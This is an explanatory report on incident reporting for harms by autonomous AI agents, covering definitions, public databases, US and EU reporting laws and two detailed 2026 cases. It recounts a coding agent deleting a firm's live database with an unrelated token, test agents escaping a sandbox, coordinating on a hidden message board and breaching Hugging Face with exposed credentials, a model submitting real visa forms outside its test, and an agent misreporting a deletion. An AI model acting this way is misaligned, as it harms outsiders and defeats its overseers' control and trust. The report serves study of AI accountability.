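# Designing incident reporting for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

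## What an AI agent is made of and what incident reports are for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot asked about flights replies with text, while an agent with a web browser and a payment card can buy the ticket. Companies now use agents to write and run software, handle email, manage files and make purchases. Some agents have caused harm by deleting databases, buying things nobody asked them to buy and breaking into other companies' computers.

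Incident reporting is the organised collection of accounts of harmful or nearly harmful events, so that somebody can act on them. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have done it for decades, but it is new for AI agents. One difficulty is that several companies usually supply the parts of one agent, so when something goes wrong, there may be nobody who saw the whole event.

### One booking, several owners

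Suppose a consultant asks the agent in a travel company's app to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel near a conference, for under 900 euros in total. The request goes first to the scaffolding, the software around the model that builds its prompts, passes its commands to tools and applies checks. (Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) use "harness" for roughly this layer.) The scaffolding adds the travel company's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model.

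The model returns text, usually some reasoning followed by a command in a fixed format, such as a flight search with two dates. The model cannot search by itself, so the scaffolding picks out the command and checks it against the travel company's rules, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the user approve every payment. It then passes the command to a tool, which is anything the agent acts through. Here the tool is the airline's booking service. The scaffolding adds the results to the bundle, and the model produces its next command. This loop may run dozens of times before a confirmation reaches the consultant's inbox.

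The company that made the model is the developer. The travel company, which built a product on it, is the deployer, and the consultant is the user. One party can be all three, as when an AI company's engineers use their own coding agent, but this is unusual. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agents, found that only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the other agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

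*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need to explain an agent's behaviour. The table matches the main records with the party most likely to hold each in the Lisbon booking.

| Part | Owner | Records the owner is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Request and permissions | User | Messages to the agent, accounts and permissions granted, browser and profile settings |
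| Scaffolding | Travel company (deployer) | System prompt, text sent to and received from the model, commands and results, outputs of filters and checks, history of code changes |
| Model | Developer | Exact version and settings, training documents and change logs, reasoning text, a time-limited copy of inputs and outputs |
| Tools | Airline, hotel site, card company | State of the booking before and after each command, error codes, access limits, logins |

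Ezell and colleagues address most of their record-keeping advice to "developers and deployers" together, overlooking the practical problem that the two hold different records. The travel company can produce its system prompt but not the model's training history, and the reverse is mostly true of the developer. The airline had no part in designing the agent and may not know that an agent made the booking.

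Developers also keep records for only a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a consultant reaches Lisbon six weeks after booking and finds that the hotel room is for the wrong week, the developer may already have deleted its copy of the records.

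The room could be for the wrong week for several reasons. The request may have been ambiguous, the scaffolding may have trimmed a long web page and cut off the dates, the hotel site may have returned an error that never reached the model, or the model may have misread a calendar. The hotel's page may also have contained a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if they came from its user. These explanations would show up in different rows of the table, and two or three of them could be true at once. Investigators therefore speak of contributing factors. A contributing factor is a condition without which the event would have been less likely or less harmful, and one event usually has several.

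The injured party may have no records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent exploring a booking service removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the place. The member who lost the place had no connection with the agent, its user or the request.

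### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an agent's actions contributed to harm, including intrusion into someone else's system. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a booking agent having a stored card and no spending cap. Hazards can go unnoticed for months.

The organisations that collect AI incidents define these categories differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm resulted. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, so the term covers both near misses and dangerous conditions.

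The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build from published sources, counts near misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. They say "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A danger that has not yet produced an event is an "issue". One example is research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

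An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually is not.

If the booking agent tries to spend 4,000 euros and the consultant's bank blocks the payment, the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident and the OECD would count it as a hazard. If the travel company's own spending cap blocks the payment instead, the OECD could still call it a hazard, since the next attempt might get through, but under the database's rule it usually would not be recorded. That rule is a sensible way to keep trivia out of an archive of public harms, but it would exclude most of the events useful to a travel company trying to learn how often its agent attempts absurd purchases.

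*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement over unrealised harm across laws and databases generally. It also quotes the definition used by the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which covers potential harm but only in an event "that becomes public". That definition excludes failures that a company keeps secret.

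### Four purposes

Where to draw the line depends on the purpose of the reports, which Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem. There are at least four possible purposes.

A report can warn people at risk. If a hotel site carries a prompt injection, other travel companies need to hear about it within hours, and a rough account naming the site is enough. A report can also help engineers learn why the agent failed. This requires the full trace (the time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results) and a frank account from the people who built the agent, which may take weeks. Reports can help hold people accountable if they name the parties and contain facts that would stand up in a dispute. They can also feed statistics if every reporter fills in the same fields in the same way and someone knows the total number of bookings made by agents. Without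 that total, a rise in reports could mean worse agents, more agents or more diligent reporters.

Of these conflicts, researchers have studied the one between learning and accountability most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting in nine American industries, from aviation and nuclear power to dams and pesticides, and divides the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The first two columns below come from that paper. The other two show how a system for booking agents might look if it served only one of the two goals. Their entries on who receives reports and what happens afterwards follow the pattern the paper describes, and the rest extrapolate from it.

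| Dimension | Options | Built for learning | Built for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, accountability for harm | Safety learning | Accountability |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Engineers and companies report to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and the public report to a regulator |
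| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whatever teaches something | Whatever the law covers |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations (hazards exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events | All of them | Mainly harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Open, at least to the regulator |
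| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Information sharing | Audit, disclosure, penalties |

An engineer at the travel company who knows that the spending check was switched off during a rush release will readily say so in the third column, but will want a lawyer before doing so in the fourth. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, for reasons like this, and they suggest a separate system for each. Their model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American airlines but had NASA run that system. NASA does not regulate the airlines and can promise reporters anonymity and some protection from liability.

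Wei and Heim picked their cases to illustrate the framework, so the cases show what mature industries do but don't quite test whether separate systems outperform combined ones. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because an airline pilot sees most of what happens in the cockpit, while nobody in the Lisbon booking has that view. A confidential report from the travel company alone would lack the developer's and the airline's records.

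Incidents involving agents can be hard to classify as either safety or security incidents. Wei and Heim define safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security work as protecting the system from outsiders. They leave attacks on AI systems out of their study. They also note that sharing details of hazards helps people learn about safety, whereas sharing details of a security weakness can help attackers. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak a customer's email is both a safety and a security incident, so there are reasons to publish the report and reasons to withhold it.

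### What the public databases can show

Most of what outsiders know about agent incidents comes from public databases. In June 2026, the AIAAIC repository held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505, according to Wang and colleagues. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur. According to the OECD, its monitor automatically sorts about 1,000 AI-related news events a day using language models, which classify 10 to 30 of them as incidents or hazards.

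These collections are good at showing that a kind of failure exists, but they miss a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared the records with "agent" in the title, 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and found only six events in both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to investors, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large English-speaking companies. The editors of the AI Incident Database describe much the same bias in their own database. No shared collection exists for the odd, undramatic failures that companies find in their own agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

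Even for the events they do contain, the databases can rarely show why the agent acted as it did. A journalist can usually get the outcome, a screenshot or two from the user and a statement from the company. The system prompt, the trace and the state of the tools stay with their owners. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two large databases records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. (They add that neither records who bore the harm. That seems too strong, since the AI Incident Database has a field for harmed parties.)

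*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether a better form would fix this. The registry has fields designed for agents, including tool access, autonomy, how the trouble entered and whether safeguards held, and was filled in from 487 public disclosures. Tool access was "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources had no information on how the safeguards had performed. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which is a reason to be cautious about their choice of cases, but it is hard to see how that would produce blanks. The information was not in the public sources, so no form could have extracted it.

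Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public advisories explained the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But the public record doesn't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults would probably need different repairs. The model's reasoning text would help to tell them apart, though not with certainty, because such text does not always match the process that produced the action.

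The problem is worse for the OECD's monitor because it adds articles to an event for only four days. A proper investigation of an agent's logs takes longer than that, so articles about its findings are likely to show up as a separate event.

Incident counts also don't measure how often agents cause harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm to somebody. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. Because the share depends heavily on who publishes, they warn against reading it as the risk of using an agent.

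### Three older reporting practices

Other fields have had to collect information that does not reach the newspapers, and three of them have long experience with part of the problem that agents pose.

Drug safety reporting had to detect harms that were too rare to appear in trials and that each doctor might see only once or twice. After thalidomide, a sedative sold from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, governments set up central offices to collect doctors' reports of suspected reactions and compare them.

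In the 1990s, security companies caused confusion by each using their own names for the same software flaws. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given each listed flaw one public identifier, so that everyone whose product contains the flaw can tell that a warning concerns them.

Hospitals began asking staff to report mistakes and near misses in order to fix the procedures that had allowed them. This relied on nurses and doctors disclosing errors on their own wards, which they had good reason to keep quiet about if the usual response was blame.

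## Two agent incidents traced through model, software, tools and people

Most public accounts of agent incidents come from one side. Two incidents in 2026 are better documented because companies on both sides published what they had seen. In April, a coding agent deleted a small software firm's database. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

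### The deleted database at PocketOS

A better-known deletion happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was building a project with Replit's coding agent. During a code freeze, when nobody is meant to change anything, the agent deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, according to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on the evidence an insurer would need after an AI loss. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and Wang, Alam and colleagues later rebuilt the event to test its cause in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). The April 2026 case is similar but a better example, because the hosting service explained its part in some detail.

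PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the deployer and PocketOS the user, and Railway's service was one of the tools.

The main source for what the agent did is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. Crane doesn't reproduce the request given to the agent, or say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Partway through the task, the agent found that some login details didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.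 This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

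When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence because the model wrote it after the event for a user who plainly wanted an admission. In the Replit case, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends relying on logs and the state of the database instead of the agent's narrative. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. So the written rules may not quite have covered the case, although Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against actions that could destroy a live system.

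Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, accepted the deletion because the token was valid. It handled the agent's request like one from any of the customer's own scripts. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately.

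Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane writes that Railway's process gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane adds that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one covering the whole account. A narrower token would have reached fewer projects, but as Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. Managing domains for a live service might still have required a token that could delete that service's data.

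They also differ over the backups. Crane believed that the volume's backups had been deleted too, since wiping a volume deletes them according to Railway's documentation. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. Crane evidently did not know that these could help. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

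The size of the loss is uncertain. The Deep Dive reports that three months of data stayed missing, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports a recovery. The discrepancy probably arose because Crane's post predates the recovery. The "30-hour outage" in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* seems to have a similar origin. Crane wrote that 30 hours had passed without an answer from Railway, and by then PocketOS's customers were already working from the old backup. A database built from press coverage could easily have recorded both the three-month loss and the 30-hour outage as fact.

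People disagreed about the cause. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab focused on the agent's misreading of its task and the over-broad token, though Railway also changed its API. Baba Aissa (2026) reported from France, in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, that many readers blamed the founder. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". None of these explanations is wrong, but each leads to a different fix. Only Railway's fix has a public date. By 1 May it had given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as its website, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

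The Deep Dive found no public statement from Anthropic or Cursor, the companies closest to the agent's decision. Crane published the command and the agent's explanation, but no trace. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* points out that a customer who wants its suppliers' records after a loss needs a contract requiring the suppliers to keep them and hand them over. The paper rates the PocketOS loss as broadly reconstructable from public information. That rating seems right for the deletion but too generous for the agent's reasons.

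The case is fairly typical of the harm agents have done outside laboratories. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 63 were from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most were attacks researchers had demonstrated or events in companies' own tests. Of the 72 that harmed somebody in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data.

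| Layer | Contributing factor | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | Chose deletion as a fix, apparently assuming it would affect only the test copy | PocketOS, through the agent's own explanation; Cursor and Anthropic, if they kept records | After the deletion |
| Scaffolding (Cursor) | Rules against destructive actions existed as text, and no check stopped the command | Cursor; PocketOS for the rules it had written itself | Before, had either tested it |
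| Permissions (PocketOS) | A token with account-wide access lay in a file the agent could read | PocketOS knew of the token but not its reach; Railway knew the reach of such tokens | From the day PocketOS created it |
| Tool (Railway's API) | Deleted at once, without the website's 48-hour delay | Railway | Before; changed within a week |
| Backups (Railway) | Ordinary backups disappeared from view with the volume | Railway, and any customer who read the warning in its documentation | Before |
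| Recovery (Railway and PocketOS) | PocketOS did not know that offsite copies could restore its data | Railway | Confirmed on Sunday evening, two days later |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the second case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so one company held most of the evidence. Its staff still took more than two months to assemble it.

OpenAI describes the incident in a technical report. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards used in its products. The agents fetched the software they needed from a package server, which OpenAI ran itself using JFrog's Artifactory. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release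 drove most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

The first signs came during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note on the server to ask whether anyone had it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the server became an improvised message board.

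By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. On the same day, other agents, which had limited web access, found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used them to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July breach. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not say how the team responded.

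These were control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to, whether or not this affects anyone outside. Using strangers' tokens arguably went further, since it meant acting through other people's accounts.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

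The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked the server out late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found that agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and on 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and OpenAI's fix did not address the agents' habit of looking for security holes.

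Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues, who take their figures from outside investigators.

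Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the same week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous agent system and described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried to analyse these events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and within hours had a timeline and a list of the affected credentials. The analysis did not show whose agents they were, and Hugging Face wondered whether they ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. They in fact ran mostly on an unreleased model that was taking a test. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement.

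On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the breach with the company's own evaluations.

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Agents were then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Within a day of comparing their evidence, the two companies had a probable match. OpenAI stopped the evaluation that day and made the incident public on 21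 July.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that any law required this. Writing that month, they listed questions that outsiders could not yet answer, including whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. The technical report later showed that OpenAI had, as early as May. The outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered only 26 June to 13 July, so the account of May rests mainly on OpenAI's word.

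OpenAI names several causes. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The research model's training had emphasised persistence and sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means, which they did more often as training went on. Some of this training happened while the first message board was in use, so the model may have learned to look for message boards.

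The missing safeguards probably mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production scaffolding and system prompt could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and knew what to look for, but the result is a good reason to record the scaffolding in any report about a model's behaviour.

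OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning text, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but people received the June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. A change in procedure looks at least as important. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

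| Layer | Contributing factor | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (OpenAI) | Training rewarded persistence and some unintended workarounds | OpenAI's researchers, in the agents' reasoning text | Quantified only in reviews after the breach |
| Task (ExploitGym) | 198 of 898 tasks that no model had solved | ExploitGym's creators, who suspected that some were impossible; OpenAI | OpenAI examined it after the breach |
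| Scaffolding and test set-up (OpenAI) | Production safeguards off; many runs shared one login to the package server | OpenAI's evaluation and infrastructure staff | From the start, by design |
| Tool (package server) | Unknown flaws gave agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages | An internal OpenAI team; on-call staff; JFrog, for the first flaw OpenAI disclosed | Late May; 27 June; 6 July |
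| People (OpenAI) | On-call staff let the run continue, and evaluations resumed before leaders understood the message board | On-call staff knew of the board; the leaders did not | 27 June to 7 July |
| Outside accounts (Hugging Face's users) | Working credentials lay exposed on the public internet | Anyone who searched; the agents did | By 10 July |
| Victim's systems (Hugging Face) | Flaws in dataset processing let outsiders run code | Hugging Face, which could see the actions but not whose agents they were | Week of 13 July; source known on 20 July |

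## Deciding which events must be reported

American law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose its part in the Hugging Face breach. A company must report an event only if the event meets a test called the trigger.

Lawmakers could require a report when harm passes some threshold, when an agent causes any harm, or whenever there is a control incident, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They could also ask for reports of anything that should change the authorities' view of the risk. So far they have mostly chosen a harm threshold. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Three American states have since passed their own laws.

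### American state laws

California acted first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the exact tests. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
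- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person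 did it. A firm the size of PocketOS could lose everything it owned, and the damage would still be far below $1 billion.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exception is important for agents because they always act through other software. If something like the PocketOS deletion happened on a much larger scale, the model's developer could blame the over-broad token and the missing delay in Railway's API. Someone would have to decide how much the model had contributed before anyone knew whether the incident had to be reported.

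The thresholds also fit poorly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, but only the deception test can be met before anyone is hurt. SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries can provide early information, but they cover a company's own assessments and need not describe any particular event. The law orders a yearly review of the definitions that decide which models and companies it covers, but not of its definition of an incident.

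Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition. Both start at the beginning of 2027 and allow 72 hours for a report, compared with 15 days in California. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

New York's deadline can also start earlier. Under the deal described in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company must report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, whereas California's duty begins only when one definitely has. This may matter more than the 12-day difference between the deadlines, because no deadline applies to a Californian company while it is still deciding what happened. Neither rule helps if the company does not notice the incident. One of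 Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

AI companies have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify individuals when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or customers, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

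### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
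- serious harm to property or the environment

Two articles rely on this definition. Article 55 covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

Article 55 requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines and the follow-up reports, which are an update every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

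The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category missing from the Act's definition of a serious incident. This is the Code's most important provision for agents, because the most conspicuous thing they have done so far is break into other people's systems. The Commission's guidance counts such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

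Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may submit an incomplete first report (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability as aims of the duty, a combination that Wei and Heim rarely found in other industries. Nobody will know soon how well the reporting duty works, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

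The table compares the deadlines. New York's 24-hour rule comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the Article 73 deadlines come from Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
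| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, including from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
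| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Control incidents in the American guidance

In October 2026 three American agencies issued guidance that defines an incident by what the agent did, whether or not it caused harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls these "super intelligence" agents, the current administration's term.

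Under this guidance, a control incident is an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits their operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects an outsider. A control near miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies want companies to count near misses because they can expose weak controls, which is also why hospitals collect reports of them.

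The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. Examples the agencies give include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, the agencies consider it to be following instructions, so they would not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

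One of Anthropic's cases shows the kind of event this definition covers. In a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. Hoefer, who describes the case, thinks it looks much like a control incident. That seems right, because the model left the test it had been told to stay in and dealt with a real government office, even though it broke into nothing and may have harmed nobody.

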